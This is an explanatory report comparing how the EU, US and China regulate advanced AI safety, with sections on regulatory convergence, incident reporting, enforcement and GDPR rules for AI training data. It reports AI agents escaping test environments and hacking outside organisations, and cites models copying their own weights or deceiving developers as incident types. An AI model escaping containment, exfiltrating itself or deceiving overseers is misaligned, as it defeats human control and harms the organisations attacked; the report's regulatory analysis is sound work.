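# Whether International AI Safety Norms Can Converge While Privacy and Ethics Rules Stay National

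## What would it mean for safety norms to converge while other AI rules do not?

AI safety norms are shared expectations, binding or not, about preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harm might come from people misusing a model, a model malfunctioning, or humans losing control of one. Governments also regulate how AI treats people, what it may say, and what happens to the personal data that goes into it, and they differ a lot on those subjects. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's classification of the European Union (EU) as rights-oriented, the United States as market-driven and China as state-led.

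Safety norms would converge separately if governments agreed on safety but kept their own rules on privacy and ethics. This is appealing because engineers in China and the EU could settle on a way to check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, without China having to accept European privacy law or the EU having to accept Chinese content rules. Separating safety is difficult, though, because all these rules apply to the same models and companies, and often to the same incident.

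Differing national rules burden a developer when its system fails. Fritz and Giardini, who run the Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, use incident reporting as their example. Countries set different deadlines, ask for different content and name different recipients, so the company has to write several versions of one notice when it should be fixing the fault. Large firms can afford this, but small ones may decide not to operate in some countries. The evidence that whole companies leave markets is weaker. One of Fritz and Giardini's examples, Apple holding back its AI features in Europe, resulted from antitrust law rather than AI rules.

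A company can train a model in one country and host it in another, and a criminal can misuse it in a third, so much of what a regulator needs to oversee may be outside its reach. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that no government has the capacity to handle this alone. A regulator that can't rely on foreign test results has to repeat the tests or go without the results.

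Citizens want protection from models built abroad without giving up the rights they have at home. Even well-meant national rules can mislead them. Fritz and Giardini point out that people who get used to seeing AI labels where their own law requires them may take an unlabelled foreign video for a real one.

### Safety norms, ethics rules and data rules

Under a typical safety norm, a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release and adds safeguards if the tests can't rule them out. Several companies did this in 2025 because of concerns about biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. Safety norms cover the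 first two, but not job losses and other slow effects on society.

An ethics rule governs how AI should treat people and what it may say or decide. For example, China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content.

A data rule covers collecting, using, storing or exporting data. Data rules include privacy law and the limits governments impose on data transfers for national security. A common example is data localisation, a requirement to keep certain data on servers inside the country. Governments can agree to remove such rules in negotiations. Gasser notes in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* that the United Kingdom and New Zealand removed some of theirs in a trade agreement.

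Now imagine a hospital chatbot that shows one patient another patient's records. As a safety matter, the chatbot malfunctioned, or somebody tricked it. As an ethics matter, it told a stranger about a person's illness. And as a data matter, the hospital disclosed health information without permission, and may have exported it too if the server sits abroad. That's one bug and three sets of officials. (Fritz and Giardini observe that Brazil and the EU are adding AI incident reports on top of the ones that cybersecurity and data protection laws already require.)

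Safety norms concern severe harm. One patient's leaked file probably wouldn't qualify, but a flaw that let anyone retrieve every patient's file might, so governments would have to agree on a threshold. Safety investigators will also want the full conversation log, which contains the medical record that the data rule protects.

### The bodies involved

Four of the relevant organisations are international. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes AI principles that dozens of governments have endorsed. The G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The United Nations (UN) includes nearly every country and has its own scientific panel on AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes voluntary technical standards, which lawmakers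 can cite in binding rules.

The other three each answer to a single jurisdiction. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under EU law. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models and works with companies on voluntary standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issues binding rules on generative AI.

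AI has no world regulator. Kerry and colleagues think that creating one now would be premature, and that a loose network of bodies copes better with a technology that changes this fast.

### Five levels of convergence

"Convergence" can describe a joint declaration or a joint inspection regime, which are wildly different achievements. Five levels help to keep them apart.

| Level | Evidence that governments have reached it | Evidence that falls short |
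|---|---|---|
| Shared list of dangers | Governments sign a text that names the same dangers | Scientists from those countries agree, but their governments sign nothing |
| Shared principles | Each government adopts the same aims as official policy | Governments use the same word and mean different things by it |
| Shared requirements | Each government puts the same duty on the same class of company or model | One side's duty is voluntary, or covers different models |
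| Shared tests | Laboratories in different countries run the same procedure and can compare results | Each side checks for the same danger by its own method |
| Shared enforcement | A breach has similar consequences everywhere, and authorities help each other investigate | The statutes match but inspections and penalties don't |

The survey by Bengio and colleagues falls just short of the lowest level on this scale. Its advisory panel has nominees from China and the EU, though the published list does not name the United States. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the survey does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. It is good evidence that scientists agree on a list of dangers, but weaker evidence that states do.

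Countries can easily agree on principles. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found "ethical AI use" among the principles of 68 out of 74 national AI strategies, or 92%. When almost every country adopts a principle, its adoption is little help in predicting what any of them will do.

Governments agree more on AI principles than on the requirements that implement them. Fritz and Giardini read 11 national and regional AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 requirements that put the OECD's principles into practice. Governments gave the same principles different weight, chose different requirements to implement the same principle, and wrote the details differently even when they chose the same requirement. For example, China and the EU both regulate fairness in AI through rules on discrimination and data protection, but China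 adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight. The analysis dates from around 2024, so the exact counts are old, but it still shows why governments signing the same principles is poor evidence that they share requirements.

Matching legal texts don't prove shared enforcement. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* calls it a misperception that common rules mean seamless enforcement. Even EU members, who write many of their rules through joint institutions, can inspect and enforce quite differently. Gasser cites research on China's generative AI rules that found a sizeable gap between the strict text and the willingness to apply it. To show that two countries shared enforcement, you would need records of inspections and fines as well as the statutes.

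Governments don't have to reach the levels in order. Two of them could run an identical test for biological weapons knowledge and still disagree about which score should block a release. Agreeing on a danger, agreeing on what companies must do about it, and accepting another country's evidence that companies complied are separate matters, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

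### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and interoperability

A toy for a small child makes the differences easier to see. Many countries require a compression test, in which a laboratory presses on the toy with a set force. The OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016) lists the forces that applied at the time:

| Market | Force, in newtons |
|---|---|
| EU | 110 |
| Australia and Japan | 114 |
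| United States, up to 18 months | 89 |
| United States, 18 to 36 months | 111.3 |
| Canada | no compression test |

The EU and Australian figures differ by 4 newtons, roughly the weight of a tin of beans. The gap seems unlikely to reflect a real difference between European and Australian toddlers, but a toymaker who sells in both places has to deal with both figures.

Harmonisation replaces the different rules with one rule. If everybody adopted 114 newtons, for example, the toymaker would design and test only once. But governments would give up their own choice. Canada would have to introduce a test it had decided to do without, and the EU would have to change a number for uniformity rather than because children were getting hurt.

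Under mutual recognition, each side keeps its own numerical requirements but accepts tests, certificates or approvals from the other. Under the usual sort of agreement, an American laboratory would press the toy to 114 newtons, following the Australian procedure, and Australia would accept the certificate without a second test. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, stress that this is a modest step, because the importing country keeps its safety objectives and procedures and only trusts a foreign laboratory to apply them.

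In a far more ambitious version, Australia would accept the American rule as good enough and let the toy in because it had passed at 111.3 newtons and was legal in the United States. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two working examples of this for goods, one inside the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand, compared with more than 130 agreements of the modest kind.

Regulatory interoperability means designing different rules to overlap enough that work done for one counts towards another. The toy regulators could keep their own thresholds but agree on the same press, the same duration and the same form for the results. A single record could then show that a toy had survived 114 newtons and so cleared every threshold in the table. Australia would still have to decide whether to trust the laboratory that produced the record. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank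 and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the standard shipping container. Countries can disagree about which side of the road trucks drive on, how fast they go and even what the containers may hold, as long as the containers fit other countries' ships and railways.

These arrangements save different amounts of money. The OECD splits the cost of differing rules into the costs of changing the product, proving that it complies, and finding out what the rules are. Harmonisation can reduce all three. A typical recognition agreement reduces only the cost of proving compliance, and Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute most of the total cost to differences between the rules themselves, which such an agreement leaves in place. The saving from interoperability depends on how much overlap the regulators build.

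Writers on AI policy use "harmonisation" and "interoperability" inconsistently. Gasser counts harmonisation and mutual recognition as tools for achieving interoperability. Faveri and colleagues say in a footnote that harmonisation and interoperability mean effectively the same thing. The OECD separates harmonisation from arrangements that link different rules without making them the same. The OECD's distinction is more useful here because a government can agree to such an arrangement without promising to change its law.

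A bridge is any arrangement that lets one jurisdiction rely on something produced under another's rules while both keep their own rules. Examples include a mutual recognition agreement and a crosswalk, which is a document that maps the clauses of one framework to the matching clauses of another. Singapore and the United States drew up a crosswalk for their AI risk frameworks.

### Two claims to test

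The hope that safety norms can converge while other AI rules do not rests on the claims that governments can separate safety from values and data, and that they can keep cooperating without resolving their underlying differences.

There is a decent case that safety can be separated from other AI rules. The OECD finds that regulators co-operate best on problems that are driven by science, cross borders, and give everyone a strong reason to take part. Testing a model for biological weapons knowledge fits that description well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information on aviation safety. Bengio and colleagues have already separated safety in practice by narrowing the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropping the bias, privacy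 and copyright questions that the 2025 edition covered.

But the narrower edition still has sections on manipulation and human autonomy, and governments that disagree about permitted speech will probably disagree about what counts as manipulation. Separating safety norms from other AI rules looks much easier for weapons than for persuasion.

Some evidence also suggests that different values can lead to similar duties. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) compares the EU's AI law, usually described as protecting rights, with an American proposal that aims to correct market failures. Both define who is covered, require a check before release and make companies report serious incidents. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the American proposal was a discussion draft and the comparison leaves out China. The claim that safety norms can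 converge while privacy and ethics rules stay national would be much weaker if joint safety work kept stalling because the necessary data could not cross a border or the partners could not agree on what counted as harm.

The idea of bridging different national rules has many supporters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, calls for compatible safety evidence and investigation procedures rather than identical legal systems. In practice, that would mean common incident categories and event records that investigators in other countries can read. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes mutual recognition of rules and shared testing tools, and says that recognition will eliminate the gaps caused by divergent national standards. The record on ordinary goods suggests that this expects too much of mutual recognition. The United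 States and the EU signed recognition agreements for six sectors in 1998. By 2016, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues, two of them were operating, and they covered a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected.

The OECD, drawing on that work, concludes that recognition agreements work only where the rules differ little and the regulators trust each other. Safety tests for AI models may prove different from medicines and electrical goods in this respect. If they don't, such agreements will work best between countries that already have similar rules, and the rules in the EU, the United States and China are far from similar.

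## How do the EU, the United States and China regulate the safety of advanced AI?

The EU has a binding safety law for the most capable AI models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break it. The US federal government has no comparable law and relies on developers to act voluntarily, though California has filled part of the gap with a binding law. China has binding rules for chatbots and other generative AI services open to the public, but they deal mostly with content. Its main document on catastrophic risks is voluntary guidance.

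Officials in the EU, California and China all use the phrase "loss of control" in these documents. A large developer that neglects this risk could face a nine-figure fine in the EU, a seven-figure fine in California and no specific penalty in China.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many kinds of AI, from hiring software to chatbots. One short chapter deals with general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to those the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. In practice these are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

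The EU identifies general-purpose AI models with systemic risk mainly by computing power. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, officials presume that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That is ten trillion trillion calculations, such as multiplying two numbers. Computing power is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and change the threshold itself.

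A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to *Chapter V* of the EU AI Act, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover foreign companies that place models on the EU market, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside somebody else's app.

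Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models and their hardware against hackers, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These duties are binding, but the article is only a few paragraphs long and does not specify which dangers to test for or how many days count as undue delay.

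#### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how companies can meet their duties under EU law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the expert groups behind its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are mandatory, so a company that refuses to sign has to show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Companies that sign also benefit, because the Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for them on whether they follow the Code.

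By September 2026, 21 providers had signed the entire EU code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta declined, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and is still not on the list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers are not on it either. A Chinese company that offers a covered model in the EU has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but it hasn't committed to meeting them by following the code.

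xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the safety chapter and skipped the ones on transparency and copyright. That's a small real-world case of a developer accepting a jurisdiction's safety norms while holding back on its other AI rules. It's only a partial case, though, because the Act still binds xAI on transparency and copyright.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its standing plan for managing severe risks. The plan defines tiers of risk and describes the safeguards the company would need at each one. It must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company must finalise the plan at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review it at least once a year.

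The company then assesses the model. It identifies the risks, runs tests, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The company writes its own criteria for "acceptable" and has to justify them to the AI Office, but no official has set a score for, say, biological weapons knowledge above which a model cannot be released.

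The company must put the results in a Model Report and give the AI Office access to it by the time the model reaches the market. The report explains how the testers ran and scored each evaluation. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did rather than rely on a summary. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

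Every signatory has to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must also consider what other systemic risks their model might pose, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and even "non-human welfare". So the EU has not separated safety from ethics and data, even in its safety chapter.

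The reporting deadlines for serious incidents depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

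The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, presumably because an attack can keep spreading while the company drafts its notice. After the first report, the company sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

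These deadlines appear only in the Code. Meta, which didn't sign, has to report "without undue delay" and can argue about what that means.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

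The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Even now, it turns to technical discussions with developers before fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes these discussions as its "first tool of choice" and says it expects to hold more of them.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, sets out how it can use its powers if talks with a company fail. Officials evaluating a model can demand its weights, its source code and access to the servers that host it, up to the level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what they tested, which is sensible because a developer that knew the test questions could train its next model on them.

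In an urgent case, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It must first make a preliminary finding that the company broke the AI Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. In ordinary proceedings, the company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its answer can be no longer than 50 pages.

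The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for developers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission can request that a company comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters like documentation and copyright. The list of measures it can request doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To request extra safeguards, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The omission may just be a drafting slip, though a company with good lawyers would probably notice it. The safety duties can still be enforced, because the Commission can fine a company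 for neglecting them or request that it withdraw the model.

#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews reporting, says the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said its first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

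By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, and the EU had neither made a finding against either company nor imposed a fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

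It's also unclear whether the Act covers the two break-outs, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised from the start. Both happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second provision, Article 2(8), with the same effect. On this reading, the AI Office has no authority over a model that escapes from a lab before its release.

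There are decent arguments that companies' obligations do apply before a model is released. Article 55 requires companies to address risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale, and it's hard to see why it would mention development if development never counts. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic also recognised that they should manage risks over a model's entire life, including before release. Stanciuc describes a theory along these lines, in which the incidents would count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

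On the text alone, the case for the exemption looks strong for a model the company had never released and weak for one it was already selling, since a product remains on the market even if its maker is also running it in a lab. If the exemption holds, the EU's toughest AI rules would not apply during the period when developers know least about what their models can do.

### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cybersecurity. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

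A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before everyone else gets the model. Because the 30 days in the order come before the partners' access, the government could have a model more than 30 days before the public does. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before public access. An earlier outline of the order had a window of 90 days.

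The order doesn't require developers to submit a model, pass a test or publish anything, and it states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. TechTarget (2026) questions whether the scheme will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies. This doubt is fair, since a company bidding for a Pentagon contract might find it awkward to refuse the NSA. But such commercial pressure is not a legal duty, and it doesn't affect developers that don't want government work.

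The order is also much narrower than the EU's rules. Its benchmark measures cyber capabilities, and the order has no provisions on biological weapons or loss of control. Because the benchmark is classified, European and Chinese officials can't adopt the same threshold. Samwald and colleagues let companies redact their Model Reports where national security law requires it, so an American developer might legally send the AI Office a report with the US government's test results blacked out.

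Government experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under agreements with individual developers. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when the body was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They gave it access to major new models before and after release. The centre can't compel a company to sign an agreement, and it can't stop a release because of poor test results.

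#### State laws

The binding American rules come from the states. California's governor approved the first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Lawmakers shared some of the EU's concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes their concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control".

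California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be classed as a systemic risk in the EU, even if a start-up built it, but SB 53 would not cover it.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and if the model contributes in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a weapon of mass destruction or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier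 model.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published framework but doesn't prescribe particular tests. If OpenAI publishes a promise to test every model for biological weapons knowledge and then skips one, it has broken the law. The obvious weakness of this approach is that a company could respond by promising less. The EU's rules limit the problem because Article 55 requires evaluation whatever the company has promised.

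Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. They must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of frontier models. California's rules therefore explicitly cover models used inside the lab, while the EU's coverage of such models is disputed.

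The two laws differ most in their penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, equal to the maximum penalties for 600 violations in California.

SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer that follows the designated federal rule then satisfies the state one. The clause does not extend to foreign rules, so reporting an incident to the EU does not by itself satisfy California's requirement.

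Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

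California, meanwhile, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The European Commission had not yet opened proceedings over any of the summer's incidents, including this one. The lawsuit's timing complicates the view that the EU enforces AI safety and the United States doesn't.

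#### The federal bills

Congress could change how the United States regulates advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which the EU does not require. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. As of early December 2026, none had become law.

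### China

China started earlier than the EU and the United States. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China and have no computing threshold, so they cover a small public chatbot but not a very large model that a company trains only for its own research.

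In China, if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider has to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The provider tests its model and sends the results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews them before the national office does. In practice, the company waits for clearance before it launches. Neither the EU nor the US federal government requires a government check before release.

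Under the Chinese standards, though, these assessments mostly require a provider to show that the model won't produce banned political content, discrimination and the like. A model could pass comfortably and still be good at helping someone culture a pathogen. The terminology is also confusing, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for everything from censorship to server maintenance. When a Chinese document and a European one both require a "safety assessment", the companies complying with them may be doing almost unrelated work.

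The Interim Measures include some means of enforcement. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. Other laws provide for fines.

#### The amended Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The change was formally significant because the law is a national statute and ranks above the Interim Measures. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, computing infrastructure and training data, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

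But all of those are tasks for the state. The article doesn't require developers to test a model, publish a plan or report an incident. It gives Chinese regulators a legal basis for adding such rules later, and they may well use it, but on its own it's closer to a shared principle than a requirement.

The same amendment raised the penalties for neglecting network security. The maximum fine is now 10 million yuan (around $1.4 million), for failures with especially serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. An AI developer that runs a network could face this fine for failing to secure it, but not for releasing a dangerous model.

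China's nearest equivalent to the EU's incident deadlines also comes from cybersecurity. Under reporting rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious network security incident, and most other network operators have four hours. These deadlines are far shorter than any in Europe or America. The rules cover attacks, faults and other events that damage networks or data, whether or not AI was involved. A company might therefore not have to report that its AI agent had deceived it if the agent damaged no system.

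#### AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

China's fullest official treatment of severe AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and the country's cybersecurity emergency centre released in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It shows that Chinese officials share Western officials' concerns, such as AI spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends that humans keep the final decision in important systems, with circuit breakers for extreme situations.

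The framework's first version, from 2024, described how AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans, but classed this as an ethical risk. Within a year, Version 2.0 had made preventing loss of control one of the framework's basic principles and connected it to human survival. This suggests that whether a risk falls under safety norms or ethics rules depends partly on how officials choose to classify it.

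However, the framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law, and no regulator checks whether the circuit breakers exist. Regulators could turn parts of it into binding rules or standards, and the amended Cybersecurity Law makes that easier.

### Where the requirements match

The EU and California have the most similar rules. Both make large frontier developers write down how they assess catastrophic risks, and both expect them to follow what they wrote. Their laws cover many of the same firms, and a company could use most of one safety framework for both. The main difference is that California requires companies to publish the framework, with redactions, while the EU expects them to send the full version to the AI Office and often accepts a summary for the public. The two share requirements on this one subject, written safety frameworks, and New York will join them in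 January.

The EU, California and China all require companies to report some incidents, but their rules can treat the same incident differently. Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and the developer catches it before anyone gets hurt. Under the EU's Code, the company has five days to report. Under California's SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the company might not have to report unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. The federal executive order creates no duty to report. In China, the company might have to report within four hours or not at all, depending on how much damage the authorities think the network suffered.

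If a model's decisions discriminated against thousands of people in breach of EU law, a signatory might have to report this as a serious incident within 15 days. California's incident rules don't cover such discrimination. The two sets of rules therefore differ on whether it is a safety issue at all.

"Testing before release" means largely different things in the EU, the United States and China. The EU requires companies to test for severe risks but lets them set the threshold for passing. California requires companies to disclose their own plans and follow them. The US government offers a voluntary test of hacking ability, while Chinese regulators run a compulsory check that focuses mainly on content. An engineer who completed either the Chinese or the European assessment would have done little of the work the other requires.

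The EU, California and China all share a concern about "loss of control" of AI, but so far only the EU and California have attached legal duties to it. Companies must assess the risk under the EU's Code, and California requires them to report a loss of control if somebody gets hurt. China's voluntary framework includes it as a principle. Trump's order doesn't use the phrase.

| | EU | US federal government | California and New York | China |
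|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the rules cover | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 training operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers that volunteer models with advanced hacking ability, as judged by the NSA | Mainly developers with models above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million; New York from January 2027 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China, at any model size |
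| Published safety plan | Code signatories send a full plan to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | None required | Required, and binding on the company that wrote it | None required; Framework 2.0 is voluntary |
| Testing before release | Required for severe risks; the company sets and justifies its own limits | Voluntary, with government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No prescribed tests; the company must follow its own plan and disclose results | Required security assessment and filing, mostly about content |
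| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay" for all; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for Code signatories | No duty under the executive order | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; New York: 72 hours | Prompt reports of illegal content; 1 or 4 hours for serious network security incidents, with no separate rule for frontier models |
| Sanctions | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model | None under the executive order | California: up to $1 million per violation; New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Warnings, corrections and suspension of the service; up to 10 million yuan for the gravest network security failures |

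## How far apart are their privacy and data rules when applied to AI?

The EU, the United States and China set different conditions for training a model on personal data and for sending that data abroad. In the EU, a company needs a legal ground for every use of the data. In the United States, it can generally use personal data in any way that no specific law forbids. In China, it usually needs consent, and it may need government approval to send the data abroad.

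Suppose a developer wants to train a medical chatbot and buys data from an online health forum. The forum has 150,000 users, 50,000 each in the EU, the United States and China. The dataset contains each user's real name, posts about their health, and several months of location history from the forum's phone app. The posts were public, but only the forum had the location data.

### The European Union

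The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, implements a fundamental right in the EU's Charter. It protects people from almost anyone who handles their data, including companies, hospitals and government departments. Because the forum serves people in Europe, it has to follow the GDPR wherever it is headquartered.

The GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data, and two of them are realistic for AI training. One is consent. The other is "legitimate interest", which developers tend to prefer because it doesn't require them to contact thousands of people and wait for answers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out how this ground works for AI in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer has to pass three steps:

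1. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot can qualify.
2. It must need the data, with no less intrusive way to reach the same goal.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh its own. Regulators consider what those people could reasonably expect, including whether the data was public and whether they had any relationship with the developer.

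The forum dataset would pass the first step. It would probably fail the second because it includes names, and a chatbot can be trained on information about diabetes without them. The location history looks hard to justify under the third step, because few people who install a forum app expect their movements to be used to train somebody else's AI model.

The health posts raise another problem because the GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having "manifestly made public" the information. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling against Meta in which the EU's top court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. One post about depression could therefore extend the ban to a large number of unrelated posts collected with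 it.

The exception for public information is also narrower than it sounds. The court asked whether the person had clearly intended to make the data accessible to the general public. Someone who wrote about their own diabetes on an open forum may well have intended that, but they couldn't make that decision for their mother by writing about her diabetes.

Under the current GDPR, the developer could make a decent case for training on users' public posts about their own health, with the names removed. It would almost certainly need consent to train on the location history.

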